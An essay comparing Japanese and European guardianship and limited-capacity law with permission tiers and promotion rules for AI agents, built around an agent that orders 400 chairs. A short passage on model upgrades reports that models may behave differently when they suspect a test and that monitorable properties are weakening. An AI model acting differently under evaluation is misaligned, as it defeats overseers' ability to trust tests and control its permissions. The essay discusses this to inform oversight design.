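# Guardianship and limited legal capacity as models for AI agent permissions

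## Legal capacity, guardianship and AI agents

Guardianship is a legal arrangement in which one person makes or approves decisions for another whose power to make binding decisions is limited by law. Some form of it applies to children until they come of age, and to some adults with dementia, intellectual disabilities or mental illness. Civil codes let a teenager spend pocket money but not buy a house, allow a parent or court-appointed guardian to approve some acts in advance, and determine what happens to a contract that nobody approved. The firms that build and use AI agents now face a similar problem. These AI systems carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending mail, changing files or making payments, and the firms have to decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and how to deal with the ones that go wrong.

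### Two kinds of capacity

Civil law separates two abilities that everyday English does not distinguish. Capacity for rights is the ability to hold rights and duties, for example by owning a house, inheriting or owing a debt. Capacity to act is the ability to make contracts and other legally binding acts alone and with full effect. A newborn can own a house but cannot sell it. The *Civil Code*, as translated by Japan's Ministry of Justice, covers capacity for rights in one short article, under which private rights begin at birth, and capacity to act in a series of articles on ages, consents and court orders.

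The German code also starts capacity for rights at birth, and the English translation provided by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice calls it "legal capacity". This can mislead, because English writing on guardianship often uses the same phrase for the power to exercise rights alone. The law limits that power for a person of "limited legal capacity", who still holds every right an adult holds.

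*浪費者と制限行為能力者制度による保護の可能性* (多治川, 2023), an article on gambling debts and guardianship, starts from the principle that a contract binds people because they chose it. This principle also explains why the law limits legal capacity. Someone who cannot understand what a contract will do has not made that choice, and Japanese law treats the contract as void. The rule covers a donor who signs a deed of gift while too drunk to understand it, even if the donor is lucid the next morning.

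But the rule depends only on what the person understood at the moment of signing, which makes it hard to apply. Understanding comes in degrees, may extend to some matters and not others, and can change from one week to the next. The family of a woman with early dementia would have to prove to a court, months later, what she understood when a salesman called. 多治川 explains that the code adds a second layer because of this difficulty of proof. It defines categories, namely minors and several groups of adults whom a family court has placed under protection. Acts that fall within a category's limits can be cancelled without anyone having to show what the person understood at the time. Each category comes with a protector, who consents to the person's acts or decides for them. The categories also help the other party, since a seller who is aware that a customer is a minor knows to look for a parent.

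Legal categories are crude measures of a person's judgment, and age is an especially crude one. Japan's Civil Code set the age of majority at 20 in 1896, apparently following a government proclamation of 1876, and a law passed in June 2018 lowered it to 18, according to the Ministry of Justice's *The Act Partially Amending the Civil Code (Related to Age of Majority)*. The change let 18- and 19-year-olds make contracts without their parents' consent, although it did not make them better judges of contracts. Lawmakers accept this kind of error because the alternative is to investigate someone's state of mind after every disputed sale.

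### Guardians, curators and quasi-incompetents

From here on, "ward" means anyone with limited capacity to act, minor or adult, and "guardian" means whoever consents for, represents or assists a ward. In the narrower sense, a guardian acts in the ward's place, while a curator mainly gives or withholds consent and the ward acts personally. Tanamura and Narusawa, in *Developments in 1998-99 Legislation*, describe how Japan divided the two roles until 2000. A family court could declare a person incompetent if they had completely lost the capacity of judgement. A guardian then carried out all the ward's transactions, and anything the ward did alone was voidable, meaning valid from the start but open to cancellation. For people who kept part of their judgement, the "feeble-minded" and spendthrifts, the court could declare quasi-incompetency and appoint a curator, whose consent they needed for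 a list of important acts such as borrowing money or selling land. The Japanese term for a quasi-incompetent person was *jun-kinchisansha*, from *jun* ("quasi") and *kinchisan* (roughly, a prohibition on managing property). The stigma of *kinchisan* was one reason for the reform that replaced it in 2000, when the quasi-incompetent became a "person under curatorship". Japan will abolish that tier under a 2026 act, which the Ministry of Justice summarises in *民法等の一部を改正する法律* (2026).

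The old system had run since 1898 without major changes, according to *Aging society and an adult guardianship system* (2001), but the spendthrift fit awkwardly in it from the beginning. On 2 May 1893 the committee drafting the code debated whether to include him, and Yamada Kinosuke, a member who wanted the word struck out, lost the vote. In the minutes that 多治川 reproduces, Yamada objects that a spendthrift is an ordinary man who spends too much, that people disagree about what counts as waste, and that the spender may have a purpose outsiders cannot see. Ume Kenjirō, one of the code's drafters, replies that no judge will intervene over a little wasted money. He says the provision is for a man who could spend everything he owns and leave his wife and children homeless, and that even then the court may act but need not.

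Ume later wrote that a spendthrift might be far worse than ordinary people at managing money while lacking nothing in his other faculties. The 1999 reform, which took effect in 2000, nevertheless dropped the category. Its drafters held that private law should restrict only people whose judgement is insufficient, and no further than necessary. Ume's spendthrift is still a closer match for an AI purchasing agent than a small child is. A system that compares suppliers and writes correct business letters in four languages may still place one absurd order, and restricting everything it does would make it lose most of its usefulness.

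### AI agents and permission systems

Researchers have not agreed on what an AI agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that it extends to the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents by what the user delegates, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by how they work, as systems in which a large language model (the kind of AI that produces text) directs its own process and use of tools. Both definitions describe a system that acts, in some number of steps, without a person choosing each step, and this shared feature is the useful one for discussing permissions.

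The language model in an AI agent acts only through tools, which are functions that a surrounding program runs for it, such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, sending a message or making a payment. After the user states a goal, the model writes a call to one of these tools with the details filled in, the program executes the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Given a one-sentence instruction, a consumer assistant with access to its user's mailbox and payment card can compare washing machines, order one, and write to the seller to arrange a delivery date.

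A permission system sits between the call and its execution. Every proposed action meets one of three outcomes:

- **Allow:** the program executes the action at once.
- **Ask:** the program holds the action and shows it to an approver, usually the user but sometimes another program, who lets it through or turns it down.
- **Refuse:** the program does not execute the action, whatever reasons the model offers for it.

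Rules can sort actions into these outcomes by type, target or size. An owner might allow the agent to read mail, require approval before it writes to a new address, and bar it from changing the account's password. A permission tier is a predefined set of such rules.

All of this depends on people knowing roughly what the agent will do, and often they do not. Lassiter and Bent cite 2026 research by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when a human had to take over. Others hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would take them.

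### Four hundred chairs

A small shop uses an AI agent with an email account and a payment card to reorder stock every week. One day the agent orders 400 chairs at 45 euros each, 18,000 euros in all, and pays the seller a 30 percent deposit of 5,400 euros. The owner may not want the chairs, but the shop has already paid the deposit and the seller is waiting for the remaining 12,600 euros.

A 17-year-old shopkeeper who placed the same order in the agent's place, with the same deposit, would be a minor in both Japan and Germany. Under Article 5 of the Japanese code, she needs the consent of her statutory agent, normally a parent, for any legal act except one that only gives her a right or frees her from a duty. An act without that consent can be cancelled. The exception does not cover the purchase of the chairs, because it also puts her in debt. Article 6 may change the result, because it gives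 a minor who has permission to carry on a business an adult's capacity for that business. Much would then depend on whether buying 400 chairs is part of this shop's business.

Over more than a century, civil lawyers have developed rules for cases like hers. The rules cover whether a parent's general permission extends to an unusual order, who may cancel and for how long, what the seller could have known, and who bears the loss. The shop's owner needs answers to much the same questions but mostly has only a settings page to work with.

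The two cases differ in who is bound. The girl is a party to her contract, and the right to cancel exists to protect her. The agent is not a party to any contract, and legal writers mostly treat what such a system does as the act of whoever uses it. A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting deals with this attribution. The contract for the chairs, if there is one, therefore binds the shop, and the owner has no guardian's right to cancel it. The owner can get out of it only through other rules of contract law, the seller's terms, or limits that the owner put on the agent before it acted.

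### A question about design

The comparison with guardianship and limited legal capacity helps with designing agent permissions. Acting alone makes an agent both useful and risky, so designers must decide which of its acts should take effect at once, which should wait for consent, and which should stay reversible for a while. Civil codes already contain rules for these decisions when people act, along with a long record of how those rules fail.

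The comparison does not require an AI agent to be a legal person, because it draws only on capacity to act, not on capacity for rights. An agent that cannot own or owe anything can still cost its principal, the person or firm it acts for, 18,000 euros.

Other writers have drawn similarly on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and employees. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) rejects applying that law directly to AI and instead treats it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also uses agency law to analyse AI agents, while noting an apparent consensus that they cannot be agents in the common-law sense.

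Agency law is the more obvious model, since a purchasing agent acts for somebody else, but it mainly concerns how much authority a principal gave and what outsiders could assume about it. Guardianship law deals with an actor whose judgement is in doubt and whom others may exploit. Tanamura and Narusawa cite fraud against elderly people as one motive for the Japanese reform of 1999. AI agents have a comparable weakness, because attackers can turn them against the users they serve, a risk that The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* stresses. The analogy is still imperfect, because a guardian protects the ward, whereas the owner of the shop limits the agent to protect the shop.

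### Earlier comparisons

Guardianship appears in writing about AI mostly as a way to make a human responsible for a system. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare it with ownership for this purpose. An owner has rights over the AI, usually including the right to sell or destroy it. A guardian has a duty to the AI, which becomes a limited person whose affairs the guardian manages. They argue that both arrangements fail when the human dies or hides behind anonymous companies and leaves an "orphan" AI running, and they conclude that such systems will need some default legal status of their own. Their argument treats the guardian as a person a court can find, and does not cover which of the AI's acts the guardian should have to approve.

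Some essays published online apply the comparison with parents and children more literally. One considers whether a "digital mind" with legal personality would be a minor until it turned eighteen, and whether its developer would then owe it computing power and electricity as a parent owes food and shelter. It also considers whether the developer would be liable for damage it caused, as parents in some places are for their children. Among academic lawyers, Mocanu examines a proposal drawn from German law, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* (partial legal capacity), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*. *Rechtsfähigkeit* means the capacity to hold rights, so the proposal is mainly about which rights an AI system could hold, and only secondarily about what it may do unsupervised.

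Most of the legal literature is about personhood and liability, on which views differ widely. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that giving AI systems basic private-law rights would lower the risk of violent conflict with humans. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) treats AI systems as non-personal agents and attributes their conduct to identifiable human principals. Permissions get much less attention. One partial exception is *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which ties each AI agent to a responsible legal person and relies on records of who set the agent's scope and who approved each act it referred for a decision. For the 400 chairs, such a record would name the person who approved the order or show that nobody did. Somebody would still have to decide, before the agent gets the card, whether an order of 18,000 euros needs approval.

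## Fixed tiers of capacity and permissions granted act by act

The shop owner could guard against a second order of 400 chairs by judging the agent as a whole and putting it on a level where every important act needs approval. Or the owner could require approval only for large orders. Since 1898 Japanese law has mostly taken the first approach with adult wards, sorting them into tiers. In June 2026 the Japanese parliament voted to move to the second, for reasons that also bear on the autonomy levels now being drawn up for AI agents.

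### Japan's three adult tiers

An adult enters a tier only by court order. Under Article 7 of the Civil Code, the person concerned, a spouse, a relative up to the fourth degree, an existing guardian or a public prosecutor can apply to the family court, and other statutes add the local mayor. The court then examines one ability, which the code calls the ability to discern matters. *民法（成年後見等関係）等改正要綱案の概要* (吉村, 2026), an analysis from the Daiwa Institute of Research, gives the definition used in the Legislative Council, which advises the Minister of Justice on reforms. People have this ability if they can understand the main kinds of business in ordinary life, weigh the possible solutions and choose one.

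A person's tier depends on how much of the ability they lack, and the tier determines most of the powers. The "statutory list" in the table is the curator's list of important acts, such as borrowing money.

| Tier | Ability to discern matters | Acts the ward cannot do alone with final effect | What the guardian can do in the ward's name | Users, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Insufficient | Acts the court picks from the statutory list | Acts the court picks | 18,078 |
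| Curatorship | Markedly insufficient | The whole statutory list, plus any acts the court adds | Acts the court picks | 58,162 |
| Guardianship | Constantly lacking | Everything except daily-life acts | All property matters | 180,828 |

Suppose a widower with advanced dementia has to agree with his wife's relatives on how to divide her estate. If the court finds that he constantly lacks capacity, it cannot appoint a curator for that one task, because Article 11 excludes anyone who meets the test for guardianship from curatorship. He instead gets a guardian who has power over all his property and can cancel almost any contract he makes. Assistance, by contrast, already works act by act. The court selects the acts it covers and, if someone else applied, needs the person's agreement. This tier has by far the fewest users.

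Courts rarely reject applications. In 2025 they closed 42,674 cases and rejected 125, according to the Supreme Court's *成年後見関係事件の概況* (2026), its yearly overview of guardianship cases. They obtained a formal expert appraisal in 3.4 percent of the closed cases. Families might apply only when the condition is obvious, so these figures do not prove carelessness. Still, a court can give someone control of all of another person's property based on a medical certificate, without an appraisal.

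Leaving a tier is harder than entering it. The court can move a ward to another tier by making a new order and revoking the old one, but Article 10 lets it end guardianship only when the cause has gone, meaning that the ward's ability has returned. 吉村 cites a Japanese study in which about three in ten of 102 older people with mild cognitive impairment had returned to normal after five years. Guardianship requires a much more severe condition than that, and dementia is the ground in 61.3 percent of successful applications. Most wards in the top tier can expect to stay there until they die.

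The problem that brought them to court is often much smaller. Managing or closing bank accounts was a motive in 93.4 percent of the cases closed in 2025. A bank freezes the account of a customer with dementia, and the family needs somebody who can unfreeze it. 吉村 estimates that a court-appointed professional guardian costs 360,000 to 480,000 yen a year for someone with 10 to 50 million yen in assets. The fee continues long after the bank has released the money.

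The lighter tiers have grown faster than guardianship. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, the number of people under curatorship rose by 26 percent and the number under assistance by 31 percent, compared with 2 percent for guardianship. Guardianship still accounts for about 70 percent of all users.

### Birthdays, combinations and expiry dates

Minority depends on age alone and requires no court ruling or test of ability. In Japan, a person gains full capacity to act at eighteen, however badly they handle money, and cannot gain it earlier by spending sensibly. German law adds a threshold at seven, and children younger than that have no capacity to contract at all. A birth certificate proves age easily, and any errors the rule produces end when the child comes of age. The 2026 reform keeps this tier, and the guardianship chapter of the amended code covers only minors.

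Swiss law relies mostly on measures that the authorities can combine, rather than on fixed tiers. Since 2013, an adult protection authority has appointed a deputy and defined the deputy's tasks to suit the case. Under the Swiss Civil Code, the deputy may accompany the person without limiting their capacity, represent them in certain matters, or give or withhold consent to certain acts. Article 397 allows the authority to combine these roles. For example, a man who manages his wages well but takes out too many loans could need his deputy's consent to borrow and have the deputy represent him before the tax office, while keeping control of his wages. The one remaining fixed tier is comprehensive deputyship, under Article 398. It is for people in particular need of help, above all because they permanently lack judgement, and it removes their capacity to act by operation of law.

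France has kept its tiers but limits how long each measure lasts. A judge who orders curatorship or guardianship must set a term of at most five years, or up to ten for guardianship if a doctor certifies that improvement is clearly unlikely given current medical knowledge. Under Article 443 of the French code, the measure ends when the term runs out unless the judge has renewed it. Renewal weakens this limit, because with the same kind of medical opinion it can last up to twenty years, which may be the rest of a 75-year-old's life. The default still matters because, if nobody acts, a French ward regains full capacity, while a Japanese ward remains under guardianship.

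### The reform of 2026

The Minister of Justice asked the Legislative Council to consider reform in February 2024. By May 2025 a subcommittee had met twenty times and heard from organisations of people with dementia, intellectual disabilities and mental illness, and from a former vice-chair of the UN's disability committee. The Ministry of Justice summarised the options in *成年後見制度の見直しに向けた検討* (2025). The council could keep the three tiers but let people who qualified for guardianship choose a lighter one. Or it could replace all three with powers for specific acts, with or without a stronger measure for people who constantly lack mental capacity. On duration, it considered setting no limit, adopting a French-style term that lapses unless renewed, and requiring the guardian to report regularly so that the court could end the measure.

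The council recommended powers for specific acts, kept the stronger measure in reserve, and chose regular reports over a fixed term. Parliament enacted the bill on 17 June 2026. The governing Liberal Democratic Party and Japan Innovation Party voted for it along with two opposition parties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System* (2026). The government promulgated the act on 24 June, and it must take effect within two and a half years, by late December 2028. The three tiers apply until the act takes effect.

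Once the act is in force, guardianship and curatorship will disappear for new adult cases and only assistance will remain. The Legislative Council's outline, *民法（成年後見等関係）等の改正に関する要綱案* (2026), gives the detailed rules, and the Ministry of Justice describes the main ones for the act as passed. A court will need to find three things:

- **Reduced ability:** the person's ability to discern matters is insufficient. The court no longer has to grade it in order to choose a tier.
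- **Consent:** if somebody else has applied, the person agrees. The court can do without this only if the person cannot express a will.
- **Need:** the person needs this particular power or restriction. As 吉村 explains, this also means that no other suitable arrangement would do.

The court then makes orders for specific acts. It can require the assistant's consent to an act on a statutory list, which will newly include bank deposits and withdrawals. The ward or the assistant can cancel an act done without that consent. The court can also authorise the assistant to do a specific act in the ward's name. Under the outline, a court that opens assistance must make at least one of these orders at the same time. If the widower can still agree despite his illness, the court could authorise an assistant only to negotiate the division of the estate. If he cannot express his wishes, the court could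 make the same order without his agreement.

"Specified assistance" is the exception, available only for people who constantly lack the ability, and only if the court finds it necessary. The ward or the specified assistant can cancel any act on the statutory list, apart from everyday purchases, and the court may add further acts. The specified assistant can also receive legal notices for the ward and do what is needed to preserve property, such as repairing a roof. But selling the house in the ward's name requires a separate order, whereas a guardian today has general power over property. The outline also requires stricter medical evidence: an expert appraisal, unless the opinions of at least two doctors make it clearly unnecessary.

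Every assistant will report to the court once a year on the ward's situation. If the report shows that a power is no longer needed, the court can revoke it on its own initiative, even if the ward's ability has not returned. The court can also remove part of an order and keep the rest. The assistance ends when no orders remain. These decisions depend heavily on the yearly report, and the assistant who writes it may be drawing a fee from the ward's assets.

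About 239,000 people were under guardianship or curatorship at the end of 2025. Anyone still under either measure when the act takes effect can stay on broadly the old terms, apply for the new form of assistance, or ask the court to end the measure. The old tiers may therefore last for many years after their abolition, alongside the new system.

Tiers also get used for purposes their designers did not plan for. Parliament had to pass a companion act to adapt 61 other laws, including the Companies Act and the Trust Act, many of which used "adult ward" or "person under curatorship" as a category of their own. Some of the new provisions simply replace these categories with people under specified assistance. In a resolution of 16 June, the upper house's committee on judicial affairs asked the government to consider, law by law, whether a finding about someone's judgement should have these legal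 consequences at all. Similarly, if a firm labels an agent "level 3", another department will sooner or later use the label to decide which databases the agent may read, even though nobody tested the agent for that.

### Supported decisions and the fear of consumer harm

The Ministry of Justice gives practical reasons for the reform: people could not leave the system once their problem was solved, guardians had wider powers than the problem required, and wards could not easily replace a guardian who did not suit them. Japan was also under pressure from the committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 12 of the convention recognises that people with disabilities enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and the committee takes this to include the capacity to act. In 2022, after its first review of Japan, the committee recommended that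 the country amend its Civil Code with a view to abolishing substituted decision-making.

Under substituted decision-making, a guardian decides for the ward. Under supported decision-making, the person decides, with as much help as they need. A man with an intellectual disability who wants to rent a flat would go through the lease with a supporter, who would explain it in plain words and help him ask the landlord questions. He would then decide whether to sign. Under guardianship, the guardian could sign for him, or cancel the lease if he signed it alone.

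Advocates of support doubt that courts can measure judgement fairly. In its first general comment, from 2014, the committee argues that tests of mental capacity are applied selectively to people with disabilities and rest on the assumption that the workings of the mind can be assessed accurately. Many adults without a diagnosis also make bad decisions, such as buying timeshares they will never use, but courts don't test their capacity. When a guardian makes every decision, the ward also gets no practice at deciding.

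The hardest cases for this position are people whose wishes nobody can discover. Prolonged disorders of consciousness were the ground for 0.5 percent of successful applications in 2025, and some people with advanced dementia are in a similar position. Somebody else will decide for them, whatever the law calls it. Support can also hide influence. A nephew who "helps" his aunt understand a contract may in practice choose it for her, without the inventory and reports that courts require of a guardian. Japan has settled on a compromise that falls short of what the UN committee asked for. Assistants will have to give wards information and find out what they want, and most orders need the ward's consent, but assistants will still represent people and specified assistants will still be able to cancel their contracts.

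The other worry is that giving assistants fewer powers will lead to more fraud. A guardian today can cancel nearly anything a salesman gets the ward to sign. An assistant appointed to divide an estate will not be able to cancel a contract for roof repairs, so the family would have to rely on consumer law or prove that the ward did not understand what she was signing. Because of this risk, the upper house's committee asked the government to consider new legislation against traders who exploit a customer's lack of knowledge, experience or judgement. In the same resolution, the committee asked for constant review of specified assistance, so that courts use it only where it is truly necessary.

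Nobody can yet say how large the harm will be, because the act is not in force. The present system protects few people, though. It has about 260,000 users, while 吉村 puts the number of people in Japan with dementia or mild cognitive impairment at about 10 million in 2022. Many of them need no guardian, but most of those who meet a dishonest salesman have no guardian to cancel the contract. The case for better consumer law would be strong even if Japan had kept its tiers.

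### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Many schemes for AI agents resemble the system Japan is giving up because they assign one level to the whole agent. A scale published by Feng and colleagues in 2025 defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action. The next four roles are the collaborator, who plans and acts with the agent; the consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it takes the lead; the approver, whom the agent contacts only in specified risky situations; and the observer, who can only watch. If the shop's owner is an approver, the agent will ask about an order for 18,000 euros only if such an order is on the list of risky situations.

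*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) builds this scale into a risk assessment. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are and how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 or the observer level of autonomy puts the agent in the high-risk tier. This rule is meant to stop good scores from averaging away a serious danger, which is sensible, but the result somewhat resembles guardianship. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 on that dimension, so the shop's agent would probably land in the top tier because of its payment card and face the heaviest controls on everything it does, including reading the mail.

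Such scales also often conflate what an agent can do with what it may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at ExxonMobil, uses a separate scale for each. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation independently. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a human invokes each task, to A5, where the agent acts within policies that people set in advance. Assessors determine capability first, which sets a ceiling on allowed autonomy. They then choose a level at or below that ceiling based on the risk, whether people can reverse the actions, and who would be accountable.

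The company applies this method to two systems it uses. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3, under supervision, because a bad repair could corrupt other data downstream. The second answers questions from oilfield engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It has capability C3 but permission A2, which allows it only to advise, because wrongly sized equipment is hard to remove from a well. The two cases show that a large firm can separate capability from permission, but Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors or accidents at different levels, so it is unclear whether doing so makes the firm safer.

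Japanese law is moving in a similar direction, since a finding about ability will no longer determine the powers by itself. But an adult starts with full capacity to act, which a court can limit only if it finds a reason, whereas an AI agent starts with no permissions. The court cannot restrict a person of sound judgement, even if the family would find that convenient. The firm may keep a very capable agent at A1 indefinitely and owes it no explanation. A careful firm also asks whether the agent needs the permission, while the Japanese court asks whether the ward needs the restriction.

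### A promotion rule, step by step

Some recent proposals grant autonomy skill by skill instead of assigning an agent a single level, much as the Japanese courts will grant powers act by act. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most explicit rule for moving between levels. In its framework, an agent might send routine replies by itself while a human still approves each of its orders. For every skill, the agent starts by only observing. At L0, it writes drafts in isolation and a human reviews all of them. At L1, it prepares outputs for actual use, and a human approves each one before it has any outside effect. At L2, it acts alone under monitoring, and the human steps in only for exceptions.

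A human decision is enough to move a skill from observation to L0. After that the rule relies on a correction rate. The system groups a skill's outputs into consecutive windows of equal size and calculates, for each window,

correction rate = outputs that a human had to correct ÷ all outputs in the window.

For promotion to the next level, all of the following must hold:

1. The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
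2. The current rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
3. If the firm has a validated program for scoring quality, a set share of the outputs in the window reaches an acceptable score.
4. A human authorises the promotion, and the system records this.

Weber and Taneja leave the window size and the ceiling to the user. Suppose the shop's owner chooses windows of 20 draft orders and a ceiling of 10 percent. The owner corrects 8 drafts in the first window, then 5, then 3, then 1. The correction rate has fallen from 40 percent to 5 percent, which satisfies the first two conditions. The owner can then move ordering from L1 to L2, provided any scoring program in use also gives a satisfactory result. If the owner does nothing, the agent stays at L1, however good its drafts are.

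The system lowers the skill's level automatically when the correction rate goes above a second threshold, or when the agent's inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To regain the level, the skill has to meet every condition again, with a new authorisation. This asymmetry makes sense for software, because a mistaken demotion takes some of the owner's time, while a mistaken promotion may cost 18,000 euros. It would be intolerable for people, and Japanese courts generally have to hear a person before restricting their capacity.

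Read literally, the rule's first condition blocks an agent that needed no corrections from the start, since a rate of zero cannot fall. Twenty orders also provide little evidence, because one correction in 20 is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 25 percent. An agent that places an absurd order once in every 200 has a 90 percent chance of placing none in a given window of 20. The formula also counts a misspelt street name and an order for 400 chairs as one correction each. An owner could fix this by giving large orders their own level, but would then have to decide again which acts need consent.

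At L2, the human no longer looks at most outputs, so the correction rate may stay low even as quality falls. Weber and Taneja recognize part of this problem. They warn that a low rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

Nobody has yet tested the rule. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, with one language model writing the answers and another grading them on six qualities. Turning an expert's working methods into structured guidance raised the average grade from 0.717 to 0.957. This suggests that the guidance helps, at least by the grading model's scores. But the pilot didn't promote or demote any agents, so it doesn't show whether agents promoted under the rule make fewer serious mistakes than agents that an owner promotes on instinct.

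Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose assigning programming agents to levels based on proof of finished work. An L0 agent only suggests code, while an L4 agent merges and releases it unattended. In 45 real sessions from a single developer, they found that 42.2 percent of the tasks an agent marked complete after editing code had a check between the edit and the claim. The proposed target for L3 is at least 95 percent. The part that would enforce the levels does not exist yet, and the prototype records only that a check ran, so a failed test currently counts as proof.

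### New versions, new tasks and expiry

A ward who turns 18 is still the same person, with the same memory and habits, whereas a new version of a language model is in some ways a different actor with the old one's name and password. It may be better on average but worse at the one thing the shop uses it for, such as reading a particular supplier's price lists. The record that justified the old version's level is then weak evidence about the new one, yet the promotion formula in *The Digital Apprentice* has no term for the model's version. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. Khan and K S would rerun stored tasks on the new version and demote it automatically if the results got worse.

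A stricter firm could cancel all earned levels at every upgrade. But developers release new versions so often that a small shop might never get past L1, and rerunning last month's orders overnight takes much less work than reviewing another 80 drafts. Such reruns are tests, though, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that tests before release also indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Live orders under a low spending limit would be a useful second source of evidence.

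In France, restrictions on a person's legal capacity lapse if the judge forgets to renew them. Expiry dates would also be useful for an agent, but if the shop owner forgets to renew its permissions, the permissions should lapse and the agent should go back to asking. An upgrade is a better trigger than a date, but a date catches changes that nobody announced, such as a supplier starting to sell chairs by the pallet.

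A model can do worse on a new task even when the model itself hasn't changed. In the pilot for *The Digital Apprentice*, the average grade fell only from 0.957 to 0.930 when requests stayed within the same profession but covered topics that the guidance did not. An owner who watched only the average could easily have missed that the grade for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. It took a different way of generating answers to raise that grade to 0.905.

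A Japanese court can specify a single act, such as the sale of one house. "Ordering stock" has no such clear limit. An agent that has reordered printer paper correctly for six months has shown only that it can reorder printer paper, and a permission limited to that task would not let it order chairs.

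## Acts that need consent beforehand

In Japan, a person under curatorship needs the curator's consent mainly for the acts listed in Article 13 of the Civil Code. A shop owner who wants to approve only an AI agent's important actions needs a similar list.

### The list in Article 13

Japanese Law Translation's *Civil Code (Part I, Part II, and Part III)* reproduces the 2006 text, in which the list has nine items. A tenth came into force in 2020, and the Ministry of Justice's text of the 2026 reform has eleven.

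| Act that needs consent | Example | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving or using capital | Collecting a loan that a friend repays | Bank deposits and withdrawals become a separate item |
| Borrowing or guaranteeing a debt | Guaranteeing a brother's business loan | None |
| Gaining or giving up rights in land or other important property | Selling a house | None |
| Taking steps in a lawsuit | Suing a tenant | None |
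| Making a gift, a settlement or an agreement to arbitrate | Giving savings to a neighbour | None |
| Accepting or renouncing an inheritance, or dividing an estate | Giving up a share in a parent's farm | None |
| Refusing a gift or bequest, or accepting one with a burden | Taking a house on condition of caring for an aunt | None |
| Building, renovating, extending or making major repairs | Replacing a roof | Becomes contracts for major repairs to a home and other important services |
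| Granting or taking a long lease | Letting a flat for ten years | None |
| Doing any of these as another ward's legal representative | Selling land that belongs to one's child | None |

Some of the items are narrower than they look. Capital means property that produces income, so the ward can collect interest on a loan without consent but needs consent to collect the principal. The item on lawsuits covers suing but not defending, because the Code of Civil Procedure lets a ward under curatorship answer someone else's claim without consent. Otherwise a curator could delay a creditor by staying silent.

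House transactions are on the list because they are large. Long leases tie up property for years, and they need consent if they exceed the limits in Article 602, which are three years for buildings and five for most land. A guarantee costs nothing at signing but exposes the guarantor to an unknown loss if someone else's business fails. Gifts and renounced inheritances are hard to get back, and Article 919 bars heirs from withdrawing a renunciation even before their time to decide has run out. Size, duration, open-ended liability and difficulty of reversal explain most of the list. A rule that covered only money leaving an account would miss both the guarantee and the renounced inheritance.

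The Tokyo High Court explained the purpose of the list in a 1991 ruling, which the Ministry of Justice quotes at length in *要綱案のたたき台作成に向けた補充的検討(1)*, a working paper for the recent reform. The case concerned a person with cerebral palsy whose mental age two experts put at about eight. The person read newspapers and did simple housework but had hardly any contact with people outside the family. The court said that consent requirements keep a ward's property from being squandered, but that they burden everyone who deals with the ward and that people might seek them for their own gain under the pretext of protection. It therefore held that judges should consider what the person owns and is likely to sell, as well as the people around them, and may refuse the order if it would not help. The 2026 act applies this reasoning to each item on the list separately.

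### Bank accounts and important services

The new item on bank accounts mostly confirms existing practice. 渡邉雅之 (2026), in *民法改正ニュース No.1*, a law firm's newsletter for banks, explains that lawyers already count withdrawals as "receiving or using capital". Everyday spending stays exempt, so a bank clerk will have to decide whether a withdrawal is for living costs. 渡邉 advises banks to write their own standards for amounts and purposes, and warns that refusing a customer living expenses from a pension account could unduly restrict self-determination. The banks will therefore set the thresholds, which may differ from one bank to another.

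The item on services is a larger change. The old list covered a contract for a new roof but had no item for services in general. 渡邉 thinks the new wording may cover safe-deposit boxes and investment advice. The act does not define "important", so a company selling a five-year maintenance plan will have to guess whether the customer needs consent. The working paper's draft also required consent to end a service contract, but the act requires it only to enter into one. A woman who needs her assistant's consent to sign up for an expensive home-care service will therefore be able to cancel it alone, even if she cannot manage without it.

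### The opposite default for minors

For minors, by contrast, every legal act needs consent unless an exception applies. Under section 107 of the German civil code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), a minor aged seven or over needs consent for any declaration "by which he does not merely obtain a legal advantage". Article 5 of the Japanese civil code makes much the same exception.

A legal advantage is different from a good deal. If a neighbour offers a 15-year-old a bicycle worth 500 euros for 50 euros, she needs her parents' consent because she would owe 50 euros. She can accept a rusty bicycle as a gift without their consent, even if she will never ride it. She would need consent again if he gave her the good bicycle on condition that she mow his lawn all summer, even if she didn't mind mowing.

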